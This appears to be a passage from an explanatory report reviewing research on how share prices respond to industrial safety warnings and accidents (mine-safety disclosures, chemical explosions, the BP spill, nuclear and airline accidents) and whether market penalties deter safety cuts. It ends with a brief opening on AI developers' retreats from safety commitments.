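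Lenders could penalize the erosion of safety practice, but they may sometimes help to cause it. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, or conditions such as a limit on total debt, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches, as lenders pushed for lower costs.

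Spare cash does not always protect workers either. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose when metal prices did, which made each hour of lost production more expensive. Changes that only gave the mines more cash, however, reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results would suggest.

Two findings complicate the claim that investors reward the erosion of safety practice. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and discuss safety more on their earnings calls. Pressure to hit a particular forecast may be harmful even if general scrutiny helps. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its market value relative to its assets was about 6% lower the following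 year. Bad management could explain both the injuries and the lower valuation, but investors do not appear to be rewarding higher injury rates.

Market value, however, was related to the previous year's injuries but not to the next year's. If investors had noticed safety getting worse before workers were hurt, the price should have fallen before some of the later injuries. But the researchers had a rough measure of injuries and a smaller sample for this comparison, so they may have missed a weak link.

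### Injuries are not explosions

Caskey and Ozel, like Cohn and Wardlaw, measured everyday injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe at BP and may be a poor guide elsewhere. A company under pressure could also do less to prevent falls and cuts, which cost it little, while protecting the systems that prevent explosions.

Process safety may well suffer more from cuts than everyday safety does. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that serious accidents are rare, which makes spending to prevent them hard to justify to investors. A manager who stops training forklift drivers may see more injuries within the year, but one who postpones inspecting a relief valve will probably see no effect for a decade. If managers cut first where the consequences take longest to appear, they would postpone the inspection before they stopped the training. These injury studies cannot test whether managers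 do this.

The closest evidence on large accidents comes from airlines. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies, one by Rose and one by Dionne and colleagues, which found that serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower operating margins. These findings support a link between financial pressure and major accidents, but they do not show that shareholders caused or rewarded the pressure.

### Why a sceptic may not bet against the company

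An investor who sees the erosion can bet against the company by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Suppose a trader shorts $10 million of the invented company's shares, knowing that the yearly chance of an accident is 1% while everyone else believes it is 0.2%.

The accident would cut the share price by a third, so the trader's knowledge is worth 0.8% × ⅓, or about 0.27% of the position each year, which is about $27,000. If borrowing the shares costs 0.5% a year, or $50,000, the trader would lose money on average despite being right.

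If the true chance is 5%, the knowledge is worth about $160,000 a year, more than three times the fee. But there is an 86% chance that three years will pass without an accident, and a 60% chance that ten will. A fund manager whose clients review results after three years would most likely have to explain $150,000 in fees with no gain, plus any loss from a rising share price. Options that pay out after a crash have the same drawback, because they expire and the manager has to keep buying new ones.

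An investor who already owns the shares can sell them without paying a borrowing fee, but selling can mean missing large gains. Federal auditors criticized the FAA's oversight of delegated safety checks in 2011. A manager who sold Boeing at the end of 2012 because of that criticism would have received about $75 a share. Two days after the second 737 MAX crash, the price was about $375. The manager would have been right about the danger and still much worse off than someone who ignored it. Most of that rise had nothing to do with safety, but clients compare managers by their returns, whatever the reasons for them.

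Short horizons can also lead investors to neglect erosion because other investors do. Someone who plans to hold the invented company's shares for two years has only about a 2% chance of owning them when the accident happens. The sale price depends mainly on what the next buyer thinks the shares are worth, so if that buyer will ignore the erosion, the present owner gains little by worrying about it.

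### Bias or correct pricing?

The laboratory evidence has an obvious weakness, because students judging imaginary gambles are not professional traders. Expertise may not help much, though. NASA staff rated near misses as favourably as students did, and Newswise reported that both professional risk experts and ordinary people became less protective after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. But none of these people were pricing a company. A few clear-headed traders with enough money can correct a share price even when most investors misjudge the risk, provided the correction is profitable.

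That condition makes the theory most plausible for small errors, which traders leave alone but which barely distort the price. Neglecting a 5% yearly risk would be a serious mistake, and traders could expect to profit from it. An error that large could persist only if traders were unable to wait for the profit or did not believe the evidence.

Unbiased investors would also react little to erosion if they expected small losses, as the example in the previous section showed. To tell this explanation from bias, researchers need cases where the two predict different reactions.

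| What happens | If investors price the risk correctly | If they discount it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious near miss becomes public | Shares fall slightly | Shares do not move, or rise |
| Two companies make the same error, and by chance only one harms anyone | Both lose the same amount once direct costs are subtracted | The unlucky company loses far more |
| One company saves money on safety and another saves the same amount on advertising | The safety cut earns a smaller rise, or a fall | Both shares rise equally |
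| A company with many public violations has a disaster | Rivals with similar records fall little more than rivals with clean ones | Rivals with similar records fall much more |

Researchers could run the near-miss test if they had enough cases. In the worked example, a near miss should lower the share price by about 1%. A drop that small is undetectable at one company, but by MacKinlay's calculations, a study of 200 independent events would very probably detect it.

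Comparing lucky and unlucky companies is harder, because customers, juries and regulators may judge by results too. An investor who expects them to punish the unlucky company more heavily would be right to lower its valuation more, but this would look like the investor's own bias. Rivals' share prices are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a disaster may lead to new rules that cost careless companies most.

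The most direct test of whether investors reward erosion would be to compare their reactions to a safety cut and an advertising cut. But companies seldom announce that they are spending less on safety, and usually describe such cuts as efficiency or simplification. Warnings with known dates from regulators and other outsiders are easier to find.

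## Whether published safety warnings move share prices

Since August 2010, mining companies registered with US securities regulators have had to give investors safety warnings with dates. Much of this information was already on a government website, so the rule shows what happens when public information is made more prominent to investors.

The three explanations predict different reactions to a published warning. If outsiders could not see the danger, a warning with new facts should move the price before any accident, but repeating known facts should not. If investors price danger correctly, new facts should usually cause a small fall, and repetition should have no effect. If investors overlook or discount danger, even new facts may have little effect, but prominent repetition might still lower the price because some investors would notice the facts for the first time.

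### The mine-safety rule

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets. According to Voh's master's thesis, *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions*, the regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), inspects underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and has published its inspection reports online since 2000.

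The Securities and Exchange Commission's summary, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, describes two duties. *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains them in more detail.

- Quarterly and annual reports must list each mine's serious violations, orders, proposed penalties, deaths and pending legal cases. Companies cannot leave anything out because they consider it unimportant.
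- A company must file a Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order or a notice of a pattern of violations. It must file even if MSHA withdraws the order in the meantime. Foreign companies are exempt from this second duty.

When an inspector issues an imminent danger order, miners must leave the affected area until the danger has gone. The cause might be a build-up of methane that could kill dozens of people, or one worker without a safety harness. The orders therefore cover everyday hazards as well as process safety, but each has a date, and inspectors can issue one even if no accident has happened.

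### Old news in a new place

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Stricter inspections after Upper Big Branch or weaker demand for coal should have affected both groups, so the second group helps separate the effect of the disclosure rule from these other changes. If citations fell by 15% at the first group and by 4% at the second, for example, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of about 11%.

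The study covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners, according to the legal scholar Karen Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The figures below come from *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account by Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the researchers worked.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Safety citations | About 11% fewer |
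| Injuries | About 13% fewer |
| Productivity | 0.9% lower |
| Mutual funds' holdings after an imminent danger order | Fell more than twice as much with an 8-K as with the website notice alone |
| Share price after a citation | Median reaction 1.4 percentage points worse with an 8-K than with the website notice alone |

The safety results are fairly stable across versions of the study. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version, found that citations and injuries each fell by about 10%, and a conference version by Christensen and colleagues found that each fell by about 11%. Citations are measured per hour of inspection, so a change in the number of inspections cannot explain their fall.

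The size of the price reaction is much less certain. In the early version of the study, an imminent danger 8-K was associated with an average fall of 0.39%. If that were also the typical fall, a gap of 1.4 points would mean that shares rose by about 1% when the order appeared only on the website, which is implausible. The two figures may both be right, since one is an average and the other a median, and they come from different versions of the study. But it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on the 1.4-point figure.

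Timing may also distort the comparison. American companies have had to file an 8-K for every imminent danger order since the rule began, so the orders that appeared only on the website presumably date mostly from before it, or involved foreign companies. Investors may have become more nervous about mines after Upper Big Branch and so reacted more strongly to later orders, however they were disclosed.

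Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that investors had already priced the danger, because everything in the filing was already available on MSHA's website. Christensen and colleagues attribute the reaction to the attention that SEC filings attract, calling them "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Investors may not have known about the website, or may have found its data hard to use. If so, the information was public for a decade before share prices fully reflected it.

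The shares may have fallen even if investors had not missed anything. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly to the filings. Other shareholders could have marked the shares down because they expected these funds to sell, or lawyers to use the filing in a lawsuit. A price fall caused only by forced selling should reverse once other investors buy the cheap shares, but a test covering a few days cannot show whether it did.

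The reaction is also small enough to fit a sensible estimate of the danger. The invented company in the earlier example is worth $180 billion and would lose $60 billion in a major accident. A 0.39% fall in its share price is about $700 million, which, spread over ten years, matches a rise in the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2% to about 0.32%. A fall of 1.4% would match a rise to about 0.62%. Investors who reacted this way may have been slow to notice the orders, but they did not obviously misjudge what the orders meant.

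### Why a small price fall might change how mines operate

An 11% fall in citations seems large beside a price reaction of less than half a percent. The threat of a market penalty may have led managers to act before any order arrived, since a company that avoids the order also avoids the filing. The rule may also have had an effect inside companies, because directors and lawyers who had never opened MSHA's website now had to approve a table of each mine's violations.

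Pressure from campaigners is a less likely cause. Voh compared 1,125 mines that had SEC-registered owners with 1,125 similar mines from 2010 to 2013 and found that the rule made no significant difference to the chance that a campaign group would target a mine. The test could have missed a change because it covered only two years on each side of January 2012, when the SEC's detailed rules took effect, and the legal duty had begun earlier.

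The safety improvements slightly reduced output per hour of work. This is some evidence that the mines changed how they worked and did not merely record fewer problems. It also means that shareholders paid something for the improvements.

Woody objects that the rule leaves out companies that do not report to the SEC. Voh could link only 1,125 of 6,282 active American mines to registered owners by name. The true share with registered owners is probably higher, since some mines have obscure ownership, but many mines have no listed shares for investors to sell. Hans Christensen, the study's lead author, has since argued in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022) that extending the mandate to environmental and social issues in general would be premature and could do more harm than good.

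### Routine reports

In *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, Awuah-Offei and colleagues (2020) studied the other half of the rule, the lists of violations in quarterly and annual reports. They compared one mining company's share price with a competitor's when the lists came out. They found no significant difference and called the result preliminary.

Data from one company were unlikely to settle the question, because it would have filed fewer than 40 of these reports between the start of the rule and the study. With daily noise of 2% and a three-day window, 40 reports give only about an 11% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.39%. The safety table is also published with a quarter's financial results, which usually affect the price far more.

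*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020), a follow-up on coal companies, is harder to dismiss. It again found no share price reaction to the periodic safety disclosures. It also found no detectable fall in the share price after most accidents that killed one miner, and only limited evidence of a fall after accidents that killed several.

These results are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues. An 8-K reports one urgent order within days. A quarterly table lists violations that may be three months old, mixes serious breaches with ones no investor would care about, and repeats any order the company has already reported in an 8-K. Olsen and colleagues note that earlier research did find reactions when managers chose which safety matters to disclose, presumably because managers left out the trivial ones. A rule without a threshold makes it harder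 for companies to hide a serious violation, but investors then have to find it among minor ones.

### A disaster as a warning about other companies

The Deepwater Horizon blowout was also a warning about every other company that drilled in deep water. None of them had spilled any oil, so a fall in their shares would reflect higher expected costs.

Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, studied 162 oil and gas companies other than BP. They measured abnormal returns over the eight trading days after the explosion, adjusting for oil prices and the stock market. The industry as a whole showed no reliable loss, but the 29 companies with offshore operations in American waters lost value, and their fall stood out more than any in 39 ordinary eight-day periods.

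Investors therefore distinguished between companies quickly, but they may have been reacting to politics as much as to danger. A major spill was likely to bring stricter rules for offshore drilling, and within weeks the government had suspended new deepwater permits. By the end of July the offshore group's loss was no longer statistically significant. The shares had not necessarily recovered, since noise over 71 trading days is about three times as large as over eight.

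Heflin and Wallace then asked whether companies that had disclosed more about the environment before the spill lost less. They gave each company one point for each of seven items in its last annual report or on its website:

- current spending on environmental protection
- planned future spending
- a disaster recovery plan, or the laws requiring one
- a sustainability report
- the amount of its environmental liabilities
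- environmental regulation
- environmental lawsuits.

Among the offshore companies, higher scores went with smaller losses in all 12 versions of the test, and the link was statistically significant at the 5% level in ten. The link was weaker when Heflin and Wallace left liabilities and lawsuits out of the scores, which suggests that investors gave companies credit for admitting bad news. But the sample was only 29 companies, and the link generally disappeared when the researchers adjusted for company size differently. It was also not significant in a version that analyzed all the companies together.

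The score measures what companies wrote about, and Heflin and Wallace did not test whether companies with better environmental or safety performance lost less. Some earlier studies they review found that heavy polluters disclosed more, perhaps to improve their image, while others found that cleaner companies did. BP had published a great deal about its safety programme before Macondo. Companies can also add to their disclosures with little effort. In the year after the spill, oil companies wrote more about their disaster plans, but no more about their environmental spending, liabilities or lawsuits.

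Evidence from other disasters is mixed too. Heflin and Wallace cite research by Blacconiere and Patten, which found that other chemical companies lost value after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Companies with fuller disclosures lost less, though this result also depended on how the researchers measured company size. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, however, shares in other oil companies rose.

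### What 44,859 news items add

Studies of one rule or one disaster cannot show how investors usually treat bad news. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) covers 44,859 reports of environmental, social and governance misconduct at 2,309 companies listed in the United States from 2007 to 2020. The reports came from RepRisk, a data company that rates the severity of each incident and the influence of the source reporting it.

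On average, the shares fell by 0.08% to 0.12%. They fell more when the incident was severe or the news appeared in an influential source, and more still when both applied. The falls were also larger when the subject mattered to the company's finances, and in industries such as energy and chemicals that already attract close public scrutiny. Environmental news moved prices significantly only when the incident was severe.

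A fall of about 0.1% is close to the 0.13% per step in the earlier example, where investors learn of growing danger in twenty small steps. The sample has about 19 items per company, so the falls would add up to a noticeable markdown of about 2% over the 14 years if none of them reversed. The comparison is loose because most misconduct has nothing to do with industrial accidents, and many of the reports describe harm that had already happened.

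The effect of influential sources is hard to interpret. A national newspaper reaches more investors than a local one, but its editors also choose the more important stories, and a severity rating may not capture everything that makes a story important. The mine-safety study handles this problem better because the same kind of order appears in both places. The two studies agree, so prominence itself probably matters.

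### Why a poor record costs more after an accident

In Laguna and Capelle-Blancard's study of explosions at chemical plants and refineries, companies with poor environmental and safety records lost more market value than others. Investors may have ignored those records until the explosions, or they may have expected companies with poor records to be punished more harshly.

Suppose first that investors had read the record and priced it correctly. An accident would then raise their estimate of the danger. In the earlier example, erosion of safety practice lifts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 1%. The table shows how much the higher estimate adds to the expected cost of future accidents at the invented company, depending on how strongly investors suspected erosion beforehand.

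| Probability of erosion before the accident | Probability after it | Added expected loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | 56% | $1.7 billion |
| 50% | 83% | $1.6 billion |
| 80% | 95% | $0.7 billion |

The differences are at most about $1 billion, or half a percent of the company's value. If investors already strongly suspected a company, its shares would fall no further than those of a company they had trusted. So if share prices already fully reflected safety records, and the accidents and their legal consequences were similar, companies with poor records should not have lost noticeably more than others.

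If investors had read the record only after the explosion, they would then have marked the shares down all at once by the 2.7% that erosion should already have lowered the share price. Their earlier neglect of the record could explain a gap of two or three percentage points.

Courts and regulators could produce a larger price effect. In the earlier oil spill example, the company pays about $10 billion if the legal cap on damages holds and $30 billion if a safety breach removes it. If a company with a clean record has a 30% chance of losing the cap and one with a poor record has an 80% chance, the company with the poor record should expect to pay about $10 billion more, or 5.5% of its value.

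Even if investors foresaw this gap, it would barely affect share prices before an accident. At a 1% yearly chance of a spill, an extra $10 billion bill adds about $1 billion to expected costs over ten years, or 0.6% of the company's value. Share prices could therefore be correct beforehand even if losses differ greatly afterwards. Badly maintained plants may also have worse accidents, which would widen the gap independently of any court penalties.

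Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing reputational penalties, which exclude legal and clean-up costs. If companies with poor records still lost more after accidents of similar size, neglect would be the better explanation. Total losses in market value cannot settle the question because they include those costs. The larger the gap in total losses between companies with poor records and other companies, the smaller the share of it that neglect alone is likely to explain.

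### The warnings that get a reaction

Some warnings before an accident move share prices, usually by a few tenths of a percent or less. The mine study's estimate of 1.4 points is the largest and one of the least certain. The reactions researchers find come within days, but they mostly look at windows of a few days, so they would miss a slower reaction.

The evidence that safety warnings move share prices is strongest for warnings about a single serious, recent event that reach investors through a channel they already follow. Even these warnings may not cause a visible fall. The regulator's $87.4 million penalty against BP in October 2009 was severe and well publicized, yet BP's shares showed no lasting reaction, though a drop of 0.4% would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary daily trading.

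Erosion of safety practice seldom produces a warning of that kind. It shows up in leading indicators such as overdue inspections, minor violations and leak rates. Companies that publish these figures usually do so in tables issued at regular intervals, and the studies of mining companies found no share price reaction to those tables.

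## How large and lasting the penalty is after an accident

Share prices typically fall a few tenths of a percent after a warning and further after an accident, but the usual fall after an accident is far smaller than in the famous cases. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. Half of the explosions killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic chemicals. On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value over the next two days.

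The loss grew with the harm. Each death or serious injury was associated with an additional loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with about $1 billion. These figures come from comparing accidents within the sample, so they are not a price that investors put on a life. The figure for deaths and injuries also depends on which injuries count as serious. At $164 million each, the 15 deaths at Texas City would imply a loss of about $2.5 billion, and counting all of the 170 or so injuries as serious would raise the total to about $30 billion.

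The 1.3% average covers only publicly traded companies. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, explains that a press search found about 200 explosions, but two-thirds were left out of the sample because the owner had no publicly traded shares. Some of the excluded plants belonged to governments and others were illegal.

Later accidents show an even weaker reaction. In *Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters*, Cherkasova and Zakharova (2024) examined 80 accidents at 32 oil, chemical, mining and energy companies, most of them between 2000 and 2020. They left out oil spills that were not the company's fault, which should have made the average reaction stronger. Over the 11 trading days beginning with the accident, the average abnormal return was −0.82%, and individual results ranged from −32% to +30%. Because the results vary so much, the margin of error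 is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the sample is consistent with no penalty or one of 1.3%. Investors did not react more strongly after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

*Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) reviewed more than 100 event studies of environmental news, including accidents. The average fall after harmful events was about 2%, but the median was only 0.6%, because a few very large losses pull up the average. The table shows some of the largest losses. The BP figure comes from Cherkasova and Zakharova, and the others from studies listed in the review.

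| Accident | Company | Trading days measured | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | General Public Utilities | 21 | −10.9% |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Union Carbide | 21 | −31.5% |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Exxon | 31 | −12.4% |
| Macondo blowout, 2010 | BP | 21 | −13.0% |

The measured loss depends a good deal on the window chosen. BP's 21-day window ended in mid-May, before most of the fall in its share price. Another study in the review found a 6.3% loss for Exxon over ten days.

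### Does the loss last?

Some losses grow for months. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard report that six months after an explosion, companies whose accident had released toxic chemicals had lost about 12% more than those whose accident had not. They suggest that investors were slow to work out the legal consequences. The estimate is uncertain because only about 16 of the 64 explosions involved a toxic release. If share prices fluctuate randomly by 2% a day, a gap of 12 percentage points between 16 companies and 48 others falls just short of statistical significance, although large companies' shares often fluctuate less than that.

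Laguna found a similar delay when comparing explosions by how much the press wrote about them. Among equally serious accidents, those with heavier coverage were followed by a smaller fall in share price over the first two days but lower returns over six months. The smaller initial fall is odd, because mine-safety orders and reports of misconduct moved prices more when they were prominent. Laguna suggests that investors take time to recognize the damage to a company's public image. But the sample is small, and the effect of news coverage is hard to separate from everything else that makes an accident important.

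In larger samples, the average loss seems to fade. Cherkasova and Zakharova describe a study by Carpentier and Suret of 161 accidents that made the front page of the *New York Times* over about 50 years. The initial average fall came largely from airline accidents and cases where the government intervened, and had disappeared a year later. If daily noise was 2%, a sample of that size had about an 80% chance of detecting a lasting loss of 7%, so the study could easily have missed a lasting loss of 1% or 2%.

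A share price that returns to its old level can also give a false impression of recovery. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed more than 250 people. Its owner, Vale, was the world's largest iron ore producer. Vale's New York shares lost about a quarter of their value in two trading days, but by July they were back in their earlier range. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues conclude that the disaster did not substantially affect Vale's value. However, the price of iron ore had risen sharply, partly because the disaster had reduced supply. Other producers could sell at the same high price without a disaster to pay for, so Vale's shares should be compared with theirs rather than with Vale's own January price.

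### BP and a stand-in without the spill

McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, tried to make that kind of comparison for BP. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other companies that represents BP as it would have been without the spill.

1. Record the features of BP before April 2010 that help predict the outcome, such as its assets, profits, debt and volatility.
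2. Find a set of weights, adding up to one, that makes the average of other companies match BP on those features.
3. Follow BP and the weighted average after the spill. The gap between them is the estimated effect.
4. Repeat the exercise for each of the other companies, as if it had been responsible for the spill. If many of them show gaps as large as BP's, the gap may be due to chance.

McGuire and colleagues measured BP's reputation with YouGov surveys that score brands from −100 to +100. The stand-in for BP was a weighted average of other brands, about three-quarters Shell and the rest spread across 14 others, including Craigslist and Walmart. After the spill, BP's score fell by more than 50 points relative to the stand-in. It regained almost half of that within 18 months and then settled about 15 points below the stand-in, where it remained at the end of 2017. McGuire and colleagues describe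 this as a lasting decline of about 50%, although the gap that lasted was about 15 points.

The result depends heavily on the comparison with Shell, which the spill might also have harmed. To check this, the researchers built a stand-in for Shell from brands outside the oil industry. Shell stayed closer to that stand-in after the spill than before, so the comparison seems sound.

The stand-in for BP's shareholder returns combined 187 large companies. By July 2017, BP's total return index, which includes dividends, was back at its February 2007 level, while the stand-in had grown by about 200%. In a comparison of such gaps, BP ranked only 37th of 187. Chance alone would produce a result as extreme about 20% of the time, so the effect is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

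An ordinary analysis of abnormal returns led to the same conclusion. BP lost about 27% over two years relative to its earlier performance, but this was far from statistically significant. The published figures imply that the loss would have had to reach about 95% to be significant, so the result is little evidence on whether BP suffered a large penalty.

### Why normal returns are not a recovery

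McGuire and colleagues report that BP never made up its initial drop relative to what its market risk would predict, and that its later performance was similar to that of Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil. These results do not show, as they conclude, that financial markets "bounce back rather quickly after an initial shock".

Suppose two companies' shares both cost $100, and an accident cuts one of them to $50. Both then return 8% a year for seven years. The undamaged share ends at about $171 and the damaged one at about $86. The damaged share has had normal returns since the accident but is still worth only half as much as the other. To catch up, it would have had to return about 19% a year.

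If investors judge a permanent loss correctly at the start, later returns should be normal. Returns would be abnormally high if investors had overreacted and abnormally low if they had underreacted. So the lack of a significant long-run effect on BP's returns is compatible with its shareholders never having recovered their initial loss.

### Legal costs or lost trust

Even a permanent fall in a company's value may include little reputational penalty beyond the legal and clean-up costs. BP was worth about $170 billion in 2009, so a 27% loss comes to about $46 billion, while it has paid over $60 billion in fines, settlements and other costs. The comparison is rough, because BP paid over many years, which made the bill worth less than $60 billion in 2010, and the 27% estimate is very uncertain. But it gives no sign of a large additional penalty for lost reputation.

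Research on environmental violations has produced similar results. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) examined 283 cases at listed companies from 1980 to 1991. Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.92% when the first report was of a charge or lawsuit. The average fine or damages award was $9.4 million, and the average cost of forced clean-up or compliance was $60 million. These legal costs were about as large as the loss in market value, so damage to reputation explained almost none of that loss.

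Karpoff and Lott later extended the work with Eric Wehrly. The larger study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and had documented fines for 148 of them, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Losses in market value were again similar in size to the legal penalties.

The subtraction is only approximate, because the first news report moves the share price by what investors expect the company to pay, which may differ from what it pays years later. Also, many of the violations were not accidents. One company had given the government false data about its chemical releases, and another had been ordered to clean up an old factory site. Disasters that kill people may damage trust more than such cases do.

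By contrast, lost reputation accounted for over 90% of the losses of companies that defrauded private parties such as customers or suppliers. Lott and colleagues cite this figure from earlier work by Karpoff and Lott.

### Who is harmed

Fraud and pollution differ in whether the victims do business with the company. A cheated customer can buy elsewhere, and a cheated supplier can demand payment in advance. Lott and colleagues contrast this with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The people who fish downstream suffer, but they aren't customers, so they can act against the company only through courts and regulators. The company's customers get the same product as before and have no direct reason to leave.

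Investors appear to care whose fault an airline crash was. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) studied how crashes affected airlines' share prices. According to a summary by Capelle-Blancard and colleagues, the losses were statistically significant only when pilot error was to blame, and not when the aircraft had a construction defect. Pilot error gives passengers a reason to doubt the airline's training and supervision, while a construction defect gives them more reason to doubt the manufacturer. Similarly, Boeing's shares recovered after the Lion Air crash while poor maintenance and crew error still seemed a plausible explanation.

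Other airline studies in the review partly support the idea that customers impose the penalty. One found that an airline's direct competitors may gain after its crash, as they would if passengers switched. But another, by Borenstein and Zimmerman, found that shareholders' losses rose with the number of deaths and serious injuries and were unrelated to the expected drop in sales. Lawsuits could produce that result even if few passengers left, and so could higher insurance premiums, which are a market penalty imposed by insurers rather than customers.

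BP more closely resembles the electroplating company. The accident killed contractors' workers and harmed people who lived and fished along the Gulf coast, while drivers could buy the same petrol as before. Drivers may well have disliked BP for years, as the surveys suggest, without costing it much money. Governments posed a larger commercial danger because they decide who may drill. BP warned in its 2012 annual report that its damaged reputation could limit its access to new opportunities, and the US government temporarily barred it from new federal contracts.

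By this reasoning, a company whose safety failures mainly harm strangers should expect a smaller reputational penalty than one whose failures harm its customers. The penalty for harming workers should fall in between, because workers can leave or ask for higher pay but may not be able to find similar work nearby.

### When rivals pay too

Accidents can also cost companies that had nothing to do with them. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident changed the prospects of the whole nuclear industry. Over the next 21 trading days, shareholders in the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, lost 10.9%, and shareholders in other nuclear utilities lost 6.1%, according to a study by Hill and Schneeweis that Capelle-Blancard and colleagues cite.

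A second study in the review, by Bowen and others, covered 83 electric utilities, excluding the owner of Three Mile Island. Shares of companies that relied heavily on nuclear power fell, while those of a comparison group that used no nuclear power, oil or gas were almost unaffected. Shares of utilities with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the one at Three Mile Island, fell by nearly the same amount as those of other companies that relied heavily on nuclear power. They should have fallen further if investors had been looking for plants with the same faults. Investors more likely expected stricter rules or public opposition for every nuclear plant.

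The 2010 spill had a narrower effect. McGuire and colleagues found no significant damage to the reputations or long-run returns of other oil companies. Heflin and Wallace did find a short-run fall among companies drilling off the American coast, which the review puts at 5.4% over eight trading days. Both findings can be true, because McGuire and colleagues looked mainly at large companies operating in many places, over periods of at least two years, while Heflin and Wallace isolated the companies most exposed to new American drilling rules.

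Spillover can aid deterrence by giving companies a reason to police one another. After Bhopal, for example, the chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care. After the 2010 spill, oil companies set up a joint service to contain future leaks, but McGuire and colleagues found no comparable programme to prevent them.

However, spillover also weakens each company's reason to be careful. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, lost only 4.8 percentage points more than other nuclear utilities. If a different utility had had the accident, General Public Utilities might still have lost about 6%. More than half of its loss therefore depended only on an accident happening somewhere in the industry, which it could do little to prevent.

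### Is the penalty enough to deter erosion?

Laguna argues that market incentives work only if the penalty is credible, systematic and proportional to the harm. The evidence is weakest on whether the penalty is systematic. Most of the 80 accidents in Cherkasova and Zakharova's sample had no statistically significant effect on the share price, and two-thirds of the explosions in the press search happened at companies with no traded shares. Lott and colleagues report that legal penalties were hard to predict from the type of violation or the size of the company.

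The size of the penalty matters too, because managers have to weigh it against almost certain savings. The invented company from earlier sections is worth $180 billion and saves $300 million a year by cutting inspections and maintenance. The cuts raise its yearly chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points.

| Fall in the share price after an accident | Loss to shareholders | Expected cost of the cuts per year |
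|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, the average explosion | $2.3 billion | $19 million |
| 4.5%, the average serious explosion in the same sample | $8.1 billion | $65 million |
| 13%, BP's loss over 21 trading days | $23.4 billion | $187 million |
| 33%, the major accident assumed earlier | $60 billion | $480 million |

Only the largest penalty outweighs the $300 million saving. The two are equal when an accident reduces the company's value by $37.5 billion, or about 21%. Smaller accidents happen more often, which strengthens the deterrent somewhat. But even if the cuts raised the yearly chance of an average explosion by 8 percentage points instead of 0.8, the expected cost would be about $190 million, well below the saving.

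The manager who makes the decision faces a weaker deterrent than the shareholders do. BP's chief executive lost his job after the spill, but at the invented company, the decision adds only about a 4% chance of such an accident during a chief executive's five years in the job.

Vale's history suggests that being penalized for one accident is not always enough to prevent another. Three years before the Brumadinho dam collapse, a dam at a mine that Vale owned jointly with BHP collapsed and killed 19 people. In 2017, Vale's new chief executive promised that the company would never again be involved in such a disaster.

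Capelle-Blancard and colleagues judge market penalties "far from sufficient to discipline firms". That seems right for ordinary accidents. A catastrophe can cost shareholders enough to justify expensive precautions, but mainly where the law makes the company pay for the harm. Lott and colleagues point out that the expected legal and reputational penalties together should equal the full cost to society if they are to deter efficiently. In industries where the victims are not customers and the reputational penalty is close to zero, fines, damages and clean-up orders have to make up almost the whole amount. Investors in those industries have little financial reason to punish the erosion of safety practice beyond the penalties they expect courts and regulators to impose for an accident.

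## How investors have responded to AI developers' weakened commitments and failures

AI developers have themselves announced some of their retreats from safety commitments, which gives researchers the dates they need for an event study of share prices. Oil companies and aircraft makers rarely announced theirs, so researchers had to rely on warnings from outsiders. However, the two AI developers whose changes drew the most notice had no listed shares at the time.

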